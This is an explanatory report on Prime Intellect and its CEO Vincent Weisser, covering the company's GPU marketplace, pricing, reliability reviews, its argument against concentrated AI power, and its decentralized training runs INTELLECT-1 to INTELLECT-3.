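# Vincent Weisser and Prime Intellect's GPU marketplace

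## Weisser's case for pooling the world's GPUs

Prime Intellect is a San Francisco company that runs a marketplace for GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI models. Customers use the marketplace to rent machines from many cloud providers and data centers. The company has called it Prime Intellect Compute and the Compute Exchange. Vincent Weisser, the chief executive, co-founded the company with Johannes Hagemann. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, dates the founding to 2023.

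Weisser worked in cryptocurrency and science funding before AI. According to AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, a conference biography, he studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences, co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange dex.blue and worked on projects around VitaDAO, a collective that funds aging research. Gabriele (2026), who interviewed Weisser for the newsletter The Generalist, credits him with helping to secure roughly $40 million for unconventional research. When Prime Intellect announced its first funding round, Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, described it as a bet on combining the industrial power of private ventures with the public ideals of academic research.

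### Why training takes so many GPUs

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer runs text through it, calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the model's predictions, makes those changes and repeats. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, described the scale of this work in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, his early 2025 interview with both founders for The Cognitive Revolution. Some well-known open models learned from 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), which would take far too long with a single copy of the model. So developers run many copies at once, each on its own share of the text, and merge the results after every step. If the model has 100 billion parameters, each copy produces 100 billion proposed changes. With 10,000 copies, developers must combine a quadrillion numbers before the next step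 can start.

This is why the GPUs' location matters. Developers normally do the work in a cluster, which is many servers in one place joined by a very fast network. Each server, called a node, usually has eight GPUs.

Memory is the other constraint. Hagemann explained that during training, the machines store the parameters and the proposed changes to them at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision, along with two running statistics that steady the updates, which takes about 20 bytes per parameter. A 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 200 gigabytes before it processes any text, and a 100-billion-parameter model needs 2,000. A node of eight Nvidia H100s, which were in high demand when Prime Intellect started, has 640 gigabytes, too little for the larger model.

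Weisser attributes the small number of organizations with this many GPUs mostly to how Nvidia's chips reached the market. When H100s were scarce, the largest AI companies paid extra, placed huge orders and got theirs first. A startup that needed 1,000 GPUs to train one model had to sign a two-year contract, because nobody offered that many on demand, meaning immediately and with no commitment. Some of Nvidia's biggest customers, including Google and Amazon, design rival chips, so by Weisser's account Nvidia sent much of its production to smaller clouds to keep any one buyer from becoming too powerful. The rest of the supply ended up spread across hundreds of clouds and thousands of data centers, and someone who needs 200 GPUs today has no easy way to find out who has them. Weisser has an interest in this account because he sells the remedy, but the motive he ascribes to Nvidia is plausible.

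### The four steps

In April 2024 Prime Intellect published what it called its masterplan:

1. Pool compute from around the world and rent it out.
2. Write software for decentralized training, which means training one model on machines in different places, joined by ordinary internet links.
3. Train open models together in fields such as language, code and science.
4. Launch a protocol, a shared system of rules and software with no single operator, through which contributors would own the models collectively.

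Anyone would be able to contribute compute, money or code and receive a share of the ownership and the benefits. By 1 July, when Prime Intellect (2024) opened the marketplace to the general public, the software for the second step was close to a first release. The third step consisted mainly of grants of compute to researchers, and the protocol was still experimental and in development. The company said pooling would unlock the other steps.

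The founders started with a marketplace partly for practical reasons. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that every AI developer the founders talked to was struggling to find H100s, and that the marketplace was running two or three months after the company began. A marketplace also requires far less capital than a data center.

The later steps do depend on the pool, though. Decentralized training needs machines in several places that one program can reach, and the pool provides them. The pool also needs decentralized training, because a customer who wants 512 GPUs for one model can't use 64 nodes in 64 different data centers unless the software tolerates slow links between them. Until decentralized training works, the pool is closer to a directory of separate clusters. Prime Intellect acknowledged this at the launch, calling decentralized training crucial for a liquid market in which compute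 is interchangeable.

Training open models collaboratively requires GPUs that their owners are willing to lend. Weisser proposed that owners lend their chips to a shared training run whenever no paying customer wanted them, and earn a reward.

Collective ownership also needs a way to measure what each person contributed. In early 2025, Weisser described the people supplying compute to the company's training runs as still "more like friends and sponsors". He wanted to replace that arrangement with a nonprofit foundation and an open network like Ethereum, a blockchain that even its founder cannot switch off. Such a network would probably need a going rate for a GPU-hour (one GPU rented for one hour) to credit one owner's H100s against another's older chips, and a working market produces that rate.

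### The argument from concentrated power

None of this requires a view about the fate of humanity. Finding GPUs was a nuisance, and a company could make money by ending it. Weisser has a larger reason, which runs roughly as follows:

- The greatest danger from powerful AI is that a few states and companies will hold it and everyone else will not.
- Access to compute decides who holds it.
- An efficient market, in which buyers can see every available GPU and sellers compete, makes compute cheap and opens it to anyone.
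- Therefore, building that market helps to keep powerful AI from becoming the property of a few.

Weisser told Labenz that he wanted to make intelligence and compute "too cheap to meter". He said the worst future would be one where superintelligence exists but only big states, technology giants and certain individuals can use it.

Weisser ties this to compute because he thinks the price of AI ultimately depends on the price of the chips it runs on. When several firms host the same open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), their costs are almost entirely compute, so cheaper GPUs should mean cheaper AI for everyone. By 2026 he had added, according to AI Engineer, that access to a model's parameters means little if a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving them.

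Weisser called the existing clouds "isolated islands" and said Prime Intellect was trying to create the ocean between them. This spared customers the tedious job of writing their own programs to check each cloud for available GPUs, which even two-person startups had been doing. He also compared Prime Intellect to Airbnb. Companies that borrow a billion dollars to buy GPUs are like hotels, whereas Prime Intellect lists GPUs that other people own, including those already listed on other marketplaces.

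In a market, chips go to whoever pays most. Weisser's own history of the H100 shortage describes rich buyers outbidding poorer ones, and it isn't clear that better information about who had chips would have changed who got them. Pooling can reduce the smallest purchase on offer, so that a team no longer has to sign a two-year contract for a short training run, and it can put idle chips to use. Both would help a university lab. These benefits support the claim that many more people can train a model, but they don't show that no small group will control the strongest models.

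By March 2026 Weisser thought the biggest risk was that the world would commit itself permanently to a single, narrow kind of superintelligence. He told Gabriele that having only one would be much less safe than having an unlimited number. In the earlier interview he had talked mostly about people being shut out. His worry now extended to AI that does exactly what its owners want, if the owners are a small group of institutions. This is a claim about safety as well as fairness, so it also needs some reason to think that many powerful systems would keep one another in check.

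Labenz had asked for that reason a year earlier. He liked the idea of a balance of power, but drew an analogy to a drug that is harmless in the leaf and dangerous once purified. He struggled to envision a stable equilibrium in a world full of powerful AI, and wanted a more concrete picture of one. Weisser answered that people would carry on much as billionaires do now, working although they don't have to, each directing a workforce of AI agents. Labenz wondered why a philanthropist would go on choosing grants if a superintelligence chose better, and Weisser replied that good founders already hire people who surpass them at particular things. In these answers, Weisser described what living in the equilibrium might be like, but didn't explain what would keep it stable.

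Weisser gave a better answer elsewhere in the conversation, arguing that nobody can defend against an AGI without having one. Prime Intellect had helped build one defensive tool, METAGENE-1, a model for detecting signs of new pandemics in wastewater. Labenz admired its design because it handles only 512 tokens at a time, far too few to generate the full genome of a new pathogen. He was less sure that a general-purpose AI scientist would have any such built-in limit. Weisser proposed keeping humans involved and releasing such systems in small, tested steps. That seems sensible, but it leaves the defensive case strongest for narrow tools and least settled for the general systems that prompted the concern.

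On extinction, Weisser declined to give a "p(doom)", the probability that a person assigns to AI ending in catastrophe. He complained that many people who say 20 percent have no better reason than that somebody else says it, and he thought the distant future was too uncertain to support such figures, let alone policies based on them. He accepted that AI has dangers, but compared it to the industrial revolution, which brought havoc and was still worth having. He also thought that some proposed solutions, such as a single world government, were riskier than the scenarios they were meant to prevent. This is partly why he objects to regulating compute. Labenz, who usually answers the question with something like "10 to 90 percent", agreed that the number itself isn't very useful but thought that the possibility deserved attention. Even if Weisser is right to distrust these estimates, he is also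 comparing likelihoods when he calls concentration the *biggest* risk.

### From a shared protocol to a product for businesses

The plan's last step gradually disappeared from the company's funding announcements. Prime Intellect (2024) said in April that it would spend its first $5.5 million on "The Prime Intellect protocol", with co-ownership of models for people who contributed compute, code, data, money or expertise. The money came largely from the cryptocurrency world. Distributed Global and CoinFund co-led the round, and the creator of the Filecoin storage network joined it. CoinFund looked forward to "tokenized compute", which would turn GPU time into digital tokens that people could trade, and to collective ownership and governance of models.

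In February 2025, the venture firm Founders Fund led a second round of $15 million. At the time, ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) described the company as building a peer-to-peer protocol for computation and intelligence. A Binance Square post that linked to the company's announcement used nearly the same words and added collective ownership of open-source AI. By April 2026, the version of that announcement on the company's site, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), did not mention a protocol, though it was still dated 28 February 2025. It described a "full stack" that runs from GPU access to training by reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did. The company most likely rewrote the text after publishing it, so the page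 is fairly good evidence that the message changed, but it doesn't reliably show when.

By July 2026, Prime Intellect had a new account of how power over AI would spread. *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* announced a round led by Radical Ventures, with the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell taking part, that valued the company at $1 billion, according to Sacra. Prime Intellect reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. It argued that pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had concentrated the most advanced AI in a handful of labs. Reinforcement learning "breaks that open", because a business can train a model directly on its own product. The main example was Ramp, a finance company, which trained a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Anthropic's better-known Opus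 at finding answers in spreadsheets.

The company planned in 2024 for contributors to own models together, but in 2026 each customer owns the model it has trained. The company promises that customer a "compounding moat", a growing advantage over its competitors. This is an odd promise to make alongside a public utility, and the company's list of what comes next leaves out the protocol.

The newer argument has some merit because it no longer assumes that cheap GPUs alone will let outsiders match the largest AI companies at pre-training, only that outsiders can improve existing models. Weisser's first premise, that a few organizations hold too much, is unchanged. Observers now see Prime Intellect as a more ordinary business. Palazzolo's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* uses the industry's word for a newer cloud company that specializes in AI. Sacra reports that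 GPU rental remains one source of its revenue, alongside managed training and running finished models for customers.

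## Renting GPUs through the marketplace: steps, prices and failures

When Prime Intellect opened the marketplace to the public in July 2024, it also published a list of problems with renting GPUs. An H100 cost from $1.20 to $18 an hour, depending on the provider. High-end GPUs sat idle 20 to 50 percent of the time or more, yet clusters of 16 to 128 were rarely available on demand or for short periods. Buyers negotiated by phone. There was no standard spot market, where customers rent spare machines cheaply but the owner may take them back, and no futures contracts to fix a price in advance.

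Some of these faults cause others. If a GPU stands idle half the time, its owner has to charge twice as much for the other half to recover the same costs. The price range probably also reflects differences in what providers include, such as support, storage and a fast network, which an expensive cloud may offer and a cheap one may not. A buyer who sees only the hourly price can't tell whether idle time or these extras explain a high price.

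The last fault on the list was that some providers' clusters were up to 100 times as reliable as others', a figure Prime Intellect credited to a publication by Reka AI, which develops language models. The figure compares the extremes, so the usual gap is presumably much smaller, but even a fraction of it would matter. The nodes in an ordinary training run merge their results after every step, so one broken node stops them all. If each node failed once in 1,000 days at a good provider and once in 10 days at a bad one, a job on eight nodes would stop about once every four months at the first and about 24 times a month at the second. No plausible discount would make up for that unless the training software could continue without the failed nodes.

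### From choosing a chip to paying the bill

The marketplace is meant to replace the phone calls with a form. (The Compute Exchange Inc., which opened a market for used H100s in July 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), is an unrelated company.) In its documentation, Prime Intellect sets out the steps for a renter who has created an account:

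1. Choose a location and a security standard, if either matters.
2. Choose a GPU model and how many GPUs to rent.
3. Choose an image, which is a ready-made bundle of software for the machines to run.
4. Compare the offers from different providers and pick one.
5. Deploy, wait for the machines to start, download a key file and log in.

Programmers can do the same by typing commands. They can filter the offers by chip, region, number of GPUs and provider, then set the memory and storage. Renters use a separate tab to order larger clusters, of 16 to 64 or more H100s, and get an email when the cluster is ready. Prime Intellect then supplies one internet address for each node. The renter still has to set up the software that spreads a training job across the nodes, and the company provides tutorials for this.

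On-demand machines run until the renter stops them, and Prime Intellect deducts their cost every minute from the renter's prepaid credits. Spot machines can cost up to 90 percent less, but another user's demand can interrupt them at any time, so they suit work that can stop and restart. The renter uses one account for all providers, and a team can have all its invoices sent to one address.

When a renter's credit runs out, Prime Intellect automatically deletes their machines and the data stored on them. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a typical price in October 2026, 64 H100s cost about $175 an hour, so $10,000 of credit lasts a little over two days. Prime Intellect sensibly recommends turning on automatic top-ups. Pausing a machine also avoids the data loss, but only one provider, Runpod, currently supports it, and the GPUs may not be available when the renter wants to resume. Anyone training a model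 should save copies of it elsewhere, either on a separate disk rented through the marketplace or with an outside storage service.

### Who is responsible when a machine fails

The providers own and run the machines. In its current documentation, Prime Intellect lists providers including Runpod, Latitude, Cudo, Scaleway, Hyperstack, Oblivus, Massed Compute and DataCrunch. Prime Intellect handles complaints itself, but because the machines belong to so many different companies, it offers no formal service-level agreement, a contract that promises customers a certain amount of uptime and compensation if the service falls short.

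Refunds are closer to goodwill than a guarantee. If a machine won't start, crashes early or can't be shut down, the renter opens the support chat, types REFUND as the first word, describes the problem and attaches screenshots. Prime Intellect says it typically gives refunds or credits when its own system or the provider is at fault. That may be enough for someone who rented a single GPU for an afternoon, but if a long training run fails, a refund doesn't make up for days of unsaved work.

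The company advises renters who need more reliability to choose "Secure Cloud" providers, or to check a provider's uptime and past performance before starting a long job. In 2024 it planned to publish performance data for each provider, which would partly fix the hundredfold problem, but renters would still bear the risk of choosing a bad provider.

### What a month of 64 GPUs costs

Suppose a team needs 64 H100s for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours (64 × 24 × 30). In July 2024 Prime Intellect offered H100s at $1.50 to $4 an hour. There is no single market price for late 2026, but EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two measures for mid-October: an index of what customers of newer AI clouds paid, and the median price in 36 advertisements from 34 providers.

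| Price per GPU-hour | Basis | 64 H100s for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Prime Intellect's lowest price, July 2024 | $69,120 |
| $4.00 | Prime Intellect's highest price, July 2024 | $184,320 |
| $2.74 | Transaction index, October 2026 | about $126,300 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 | about $162,700 |

The first two rows are somewhat hypothetical, because in July 2024 the marketplace rented out at most eight GPUs at a time on demand. The last two rows show prices across the market, and a particular offer on Prime Intellect could be higher or lower. Of those two, the advertised price was 29 percent above the index price, perhaps because large customers negotiate discounts or because longer contracts cost less per hour. Either way, a small team that pays the advertised price is probably paying more than a big one.

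A two-year contract for 64 GPUs, of the kind startups signed during the H100 shortage, would cost about $2.24 million at an illustrative $2 an hour per GPU. That is at least 12 times the cost of a month's rental in any row of the table. The contract can still suit a team that trains constantly, because renting by the month would cost more in total after about 18 months of use at $2.74 an hour, or about 14 months at $3.53. This comparison assumes that someone still offers the $2 rate.

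### How Prime Intellect earns money

In 2024, Prime Intellect said on its home page that it charged "No extra fees" and that customers would pay the same as going directly to the clouds. But Sacra's *Prime Intellect asset-light compute broker* describes a company that gathers idle machines from many providers and makes its money by charging a margin on them.

Both descriptions can be true. If a provider lists a GPU at $3 but charges Prime Intellect $2.70, Prime Intellect can keep 30 cents while the renter pays the same $3 they would pay the provider directly. The provider gives up some revenue in return for a customer it didn't have to find. This is the most likely explanation, though it is an inference. The promise has also become narrower. *Turn your gpu capex into opex*, a later Prime Intellect sales page, says there are no "hidden fees", which would be true even if the displayed price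 included a markup. Renters can check for a markup by filtering offers by provider and comparing the price with what that provider charges directly.

In July 2024, Prime Intellect said it was "bootstrapping supply" by offering its own compute at below-market prices. That September, its *ArceeAI saved in cloudspending using PrimeIntellect* listed an H100 at $1.49 an hour, apparently the company's own price, against $2.69 to $2.99 elsewhere. A new marketplace has good reason to sell cheaply until enough buyers and sellers arrive. The $1.49 price shows what the company was willing to charge, so it is poor evidence of how much a marketplace saves by making providers compete.

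Prime Intellect's annualized revenue of over $100 million, reached in under a year, isn't enough to work out the size of the marketplace, because it covers the company's training, testing and model-hosting products as well as compute. The count of more than 6,000 customers covers all of these too. If $100 million a year came entirely from renting out H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would pay for only about 4,200 of them running day and night. That estimate assumes the company counts the whole rent as revenue. If it counts only its margin, and that margin is 10 percent, the same revenue would imply ten times as many GPUs.

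### From eight GPUs to a thousand

The marketplace covered 12 clouds at launch. By September 2025 customers could request quotes from more than 50 providers for clusters of 8 to 1,000 or more GPUs, which addresses the shortage of large clusters. They could also resell unused time on reserved machines, which makes a long contract less risky. A team that reserves 64 GPUs for a year and finishes in eight months can recover some of the cost of the remaining four months if it finds a buyer.

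This also changed the kind of business the marketplace was. Unlike someone who rents eight GPUs by the minute with a click, a customer who reserves 1,000 for a year wants a named person to call when they break. Jordan Nanos, Daniel Nishball and Dylan Patel, who reviewed the company for the research firm SemiAnalysis in 2025, knew of large customers that ran clusters of about 1,000 GPUs with Prime Intellect outside its public marketplace. At $2.74 per GPU per hour, one such cluster would bring in about $24 million a year. A handful of private deals could therefore account for much of the company's revenue, although their prices aren't public.

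It is unclear whether Prime Intellect now signs long contracts for capacity in its own name and rents it out again, which would leave it paying for idle machines if demand fell. Nanos, Nishball and Patel called it a "non-neocloud startup that happens to be a neocloud too", and Palazzolo called it a neocloud in October 2026. The private clusters and the company's plans for "ever-larger compute clusters" also suggest that it does. Sacra, however, still describes it as a broker that owns no large reserved clusters. The company could easily be a broker for small orders and more like a cloud provider for large ones. Sacra's profile now lists the marketplace, under the name Prime Compute, as one of three main products, alongside Lab for training models and Prime Agent for putting them to use.

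### SemiAnalysis tests a cluster

SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a review of GPU clouds, provides the best outside evidence on quality. SemiAnalysis rated 84 clouds between August and September 2025 and interviewed more than 140 users. Prime Intellect was still testing its Slurm clusters when it gave the reviewers one with four nodes. Slurm is a program that queues jobs and assigns them to machines.

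At first the cluster was hardly usable for training. The nodes had no shared folder for users' files and lacked the standard software for passing messages between them. They also couldn't log in to one another without a password, so a job on one node couldn't easily start work on the rest. The first jobs failed with account errors, and when Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to run one across several nodes, it hung because the machines couldn't find each other by name. Nothing checked the GPUs for faults, and renters had no dashboard for spotting them.

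Prime Intellect's engineers rebuilt the setup in less than a day, adding the shared folder, the logins and most of the missing software. The reviewers praised this speed more than almost anything else, but they still wanted to see automatic health checks, monitoring and proof that the system could move data quickly at a larger scale. Health checks matter in a marketplace with such uneven suppliers because they can catch a failing GPU before it ruins a run.

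A paying customer might have had a worse experience than the reviewers. If the four nodes had the usual eight GPUs each, 24 hours of repairs would use up about $2,100 of credit at $2.74 an hour, unless the company refunded it. The reviewers also knew exactly what to ask for and could message the engineers directly on Slack. The company's 2024 home page lists Patel among its backers. This connection doesn't seem to have softened the review much, since it describes the faults candidly, but it is a reason to give less weight to its praise.

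SemiAnalysis gave Prime Intellect a Bronze rating in its *GPU Cloud Reviews*. Bronze is the lowest tier that the firm directly recommends, for clouds that meet the minimum criteria but often have inconsistent support or gaps in their networking. Eighteen clouds ranked higher and 18 others shared the tier. Five of the suppliers that Prime Intellect names in its documentation (Runpod, Latitude, Cudo, Hyperstack and DataCrunch) also got Bronze, and Massed Compute was placed in the tier below, "Underperforming". A broker can fix software settings within hours but can do little about a supplier's network.

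The rating is now more than a year old, and the standard has risen. In September 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rated only 19 clouds Bronze or better, about half as many as in 2025.

### When nobody has spare machines

A marketplace like this does best when providers have idle GPUs. The owner has already paid for the chip, so any rent above the cost of running it is better than nothing, and a broker who brings a customer can ask for a low price. Sacra's *Reservations Threaten Prime Intellect Marketplace* adds that uneven prices also help, because the broker can exploit the differences. Once every machine is under contract, the owner has no reason to offer a discount or deal with a broker. Sacra gives the example of Microsoft, which signed multi-year contracts with the large GPU clouds CoreWeave and Nebius, taking machines that might otherwise have reached the open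 market.

Late 2026 is close to this bad case. "GPU supply has gone to zero," Nanos and colleagues wrote in September. They were exaggerating a little, since dozens of providers were still advertising H100s the next month, although an advertisement doesn't prove that a machine is free. Prices also suggest a shortage. The H100 is several years old and Nvidia now sells much faster chips, yet in October it rented for well above the $1.49 that Prime Intellect listed in 2024. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), H100 prices rose again in the last week of November. The much newer B300 was $10.85 an hour, so renting 64 of them for a month would cost about $500,000. A given job would take fewer hours on B300s, but a small team would need far more money to get started.

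Prime Intellect can do little about any of this. Sacra's *Prime Intellect Relies on Nvidia GPUs* identifies physical access to chips as the bottleneck. Most sellers in the marketplace depend on Nvidia's GPUs and on capacity that the big clouds control, so whoever gets the newest chips and the biggest allocations largely determines what renters find there and what they pay. Nebius describes itself as Prime Intellect's "go-to cloud" for flexible on-demand use. By September 2026 it was one of the two top-rated clouds in ClusterMAX and, as Nanos and colleagues observed, could consistently charge more than its competitors.

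Searching for GPUs is still worthwhile in a shortage, perhaps more than before. SemiAnalysis was tracking 124 providers in October 2024 and 323 by September 2026, far too many for a small team to call. The team can still use the marketplace to find out who has 64 GPUs free next week, even if they aren't cheap. Resale could also help, because once the clouds have sold out, the only spare machines belong to customers who reserved more than they needed.

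## Choosing between scattered machines and one cluster for a training run

A customer who rents from many sellers can get a single bill, but the machines are not on the same network, so Prime Intellect's plan also needed decentralized training. The company trained one model across three continents and a second with the help of outside volunteers. It then trained its third and largest in a single cluster.

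### What a slow connection costs

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that the best networks inside a cluster carry 3.2 terabits per second between nodes. The scattered sites in their run had 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, roughly a thousand times less.

At full precision, each proposed change to a parameter takes 4 bytes, so the full set for a model with 10 billion parameters is 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 320 seconds. The INTELLECT-1 nodes needed about 23 seconds to compute a step, so exchanging changes after every step at that speed would have left them idle about 93 percent of the time.

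Suppose the sites exchange changes only once every 100 steps and round each number to 8 bits instead of 32. Rounding shrinks the 40 gigabytes to 10, which take 80 seconds to send. Spread over 100 steps, that is 0.8 seconds a step, 400 times less than before, and the idle time falls to about 3 percent.

INTELLECT-1 used this interval and compression, but its exchanges took longer than 80 seconds. They typically took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 with Europe included and 469 with Asia as well. One reason is that the nodes passed their changes around a ring, which nearly doubles the traffic and makes every node wait for the slowest connection. Jaghouar and colleagues also mention a 2,000-fold reduction, but that assumes 500 steps between exchanges.

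### How DiLoCo works

Sending changes less often only helps if the model still learns properly. The method that makes this possible is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, usually in the hundreds.
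3. Each site compares its new parameters with the ones it started from. It sends only the difference, which is the net change from all those steps.
4. The sites average their net changes.
5. An outer update applies the average to the copy they all started from. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves faster.
6. Every site takes the updated copy and begins the next round.

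Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites finish the round with 1.10 and 1.20. The average change is 0.15, so without momentum the new shared value would be 1.15. Douillard and colleagues found that this plain averaging worked poorly and that adding momentum improved results substantially.

"DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" tested the method with eight workers, each training its own copy of a 150-million-parameter model, and merged the copies every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), while ordinary training with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. But the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. Going from 8 workers to 64 also took eight times as much computation and lowered perplexity only to 14.96.

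*OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024), from Prime Intellect, repeated the main experiment and came very close to ordinary training (13.73 against 13.68). The gap was wider at 1.1 billion parameters. With four workers, ordinary training reached 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 when merging every 125 steps and 11.14 when merging every 500. A single worker with a quarter of the data reached 11.85, so the 500-step version captured only about half the benefit of the extra machines.

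DiLoCo also makes slow progress early in training. Hagemann told The Cognitive Revolution that all the copies of the model learn much the same thing at first, so merging them adds little. Later the copies improve in different ways, and the method catches up. This makes it a poor choice for short runs, which are probably what most small teams want.

In a real-world test, Jaghouar and colleagues ran one node at each of four commercial clouds, Hyperstack in Canada, DataCrunch in Finland, Voltage Park in Texas and Runpod in Delaware. The nodes trained independently for 67.5 minutes, then spent about five minutes, or 6.9 percent of the time, exchanging changes. Each node had eight H100s, but differences in their other hardware made some slower, so the fastest had to wait. Three of these clouds also sell through the marketplace, so this is the closest the company came to testing a setup that a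 customer might assemble there, although it isn't clear whether the company rented the nodes through the marketplace.

### INTELLECT-1: 10 billion parameters on three continents

INTELLECT-1 was about nine times as large. From 10 October to 22 November 2024, up to 14 nodes (112 H100s) in five countries trained it from scratch on a trillion tokens. Thirty contributors supplied the nodes, joining and leaving during the run. Nodes spent about 96 percent of the time computing when they were all in the United States, and 83 percent when they were on three continents.

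The software had to keep the run going when machines failed. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds and continued with the rest. Adding a node was harder because the new node first had to copy the current model from another, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The whole run paused during the copying, because nodes that joined without a pause disturbed the training slightly. When 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy. Hagemann said the team also had to fix many unforeseen faults during the run, sometimes stopping for a couple of hours.

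INTELLECT-1 was respectable for its size and training data but not impressive. It scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Meta's LLaMA-7B, an early 2023 model also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1, and the larger LLaMA-13B scored 46.9. INTELLECT-1 did worse than LLaMA-7B on some other tests, including school mathematics. Hagemann acknowledged that the company couldn't afford to train the same model in one cluster for comparison, so nobody knows whether using scattered machines made the model worse, or by how much.

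Using scattered machines didn't slow training much. INTELLECT-1's GPUs ran at 36 to 41 percent of their theoretical maximum, while *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a 2025 survey, gives 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3. But Llama 3 was a much larger run, with 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and 16,000 H100s. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the two runs the survey compares differ about 600-fold in computation.

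More donors alone would not close that gap. Suppose each site had ten times as many GPUs and trained a model ten times as large. Each training step would take about as long as before, but each site would have ten times as much data to send. Over the same internet connections, for every 38 minutes of training, the global exchange would take about 78 minutes instead of about 8. In early 2025 Hagemann said that the traffic was still too heavy for a 100-billion-parameter model. He also said that the method scaled well to about 16 workers, but that a truly distributed run would need hundreds or thousands.

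### INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning with strangers

Reinforcement learning tolerates slow connections better because some machines, the workers, can generate attempts while another, the trainer, updates the model. The workers don't have to merge anything with one another. They need a recent copy of the model, and they send back text and scores, which are tiny compared with a full set of parameter changes.

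Workers can also use a slightly older copy of the model, since a correct solution from it is still a useful example. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that in trials with a small model, performance didn't drop when the workers' copies were up to four steps out of date.

Prime Intellect then applied this method to QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, in a series of runs over two weeks. Sending the 62-gigabyte model to all the workers took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the workers kept generating text with the previous version, and the trainer, which needed 21 or 22 minutes for each round, was seldom idle. The workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer.

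The trainer ran on an ordinary cluster that the company trusted, and the servers that coordinated the workers were also centralized. Outsiders did most of the computing, but the model was updated only on the trusted cluster.

An outsider who gets credit for attempts has a reason to cheat, such as by running a smaller, cheaper model. Prime Intellect uses a method called TOPLOC to check the work afterwards. As a worker generates text, its software records a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model has to write one token after another but can read them all at once. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, so a 10,000-token answer needs about 80 kilobytes. In the tests in *TOPLOC* (2025), the method caught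 every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms.

INTELLECT-2 had several other checks:

- A formula assigned the problems, so workers couldn't pick easy ones.
- Validators rejected answers that ended at an implausible point, because stopping early saves money.
- They looked for the odd pattern of unlikely tokens that appears when a small model writes the text and the large one only produces the fingerprints.

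Validators checked a random sample of the work, and the system penalized and expelled workers who failed these checks. The scores look less secure, because workers tested the model's code on their own machines and the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe cover only whether a reported score falls within a plausible range. A worker might have reported a failed attempt as a success without being caught.

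The trained model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B. It scored 78.8 against 76.6 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 67.8 against 66.1 on a programming test, and it got a little worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already gone through. The run is good evidence that strangers can do most of the work and that the company can check it, but the gains are too small to show much about how good a model they could produce.

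### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

For the next model, the company used 512 H200s in a single cluster of 64 nodes for two months. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on the 2024 AIME, against 84.6 for Z.ai's own finished version of the same model, and 69.3 against 61.5 on programming. These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's. The cluster alone can't explain the difference, because the starting model, training tasks and amount of computation also differed. Z.ai had also already pre-trained the model, while the INTELLECT-1 team had to pre-train theirs from scratch.

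Prime Intellect hasn't given a reason for choosing one site. Its announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, only describes the cluster, but Senghaas and colleagues explain that they needed a fast network because the slowest connection holds up each exchange. They used links of 400 gigabits per second, tested them before every run and isolated faulty nodes. All 512 GPUs trained the model together while it was learning from worked examples, which would have been impractical over the internet without a method like DiLoCo.

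It is less clear why the team used one cluster for the reinforcement learning stage. Only 16 nodes updated the model, while 44 wrote attempts, and Senghaas and colleagues note that their software could spread the writing over several clusters. At INTELLECT-2's average transfer speed, sending a new copy of this larger model to distant workers would take about 48 minutes, or roughly two training steps. The team could probably have tolerated that delay, since it accepted single attempts written by up to eight successive versions of the model. It more likely chose one cluster for convenience, because it already had the cluster for the earlier stage and one site is much easier to manage than several.

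The company says it concluded from INTELLECT-2 that workers and trainer should never wait for each other, and it used the same approach for INTELLECT-3. This helped even on a fast network, because some attempts take far longer to write than others.

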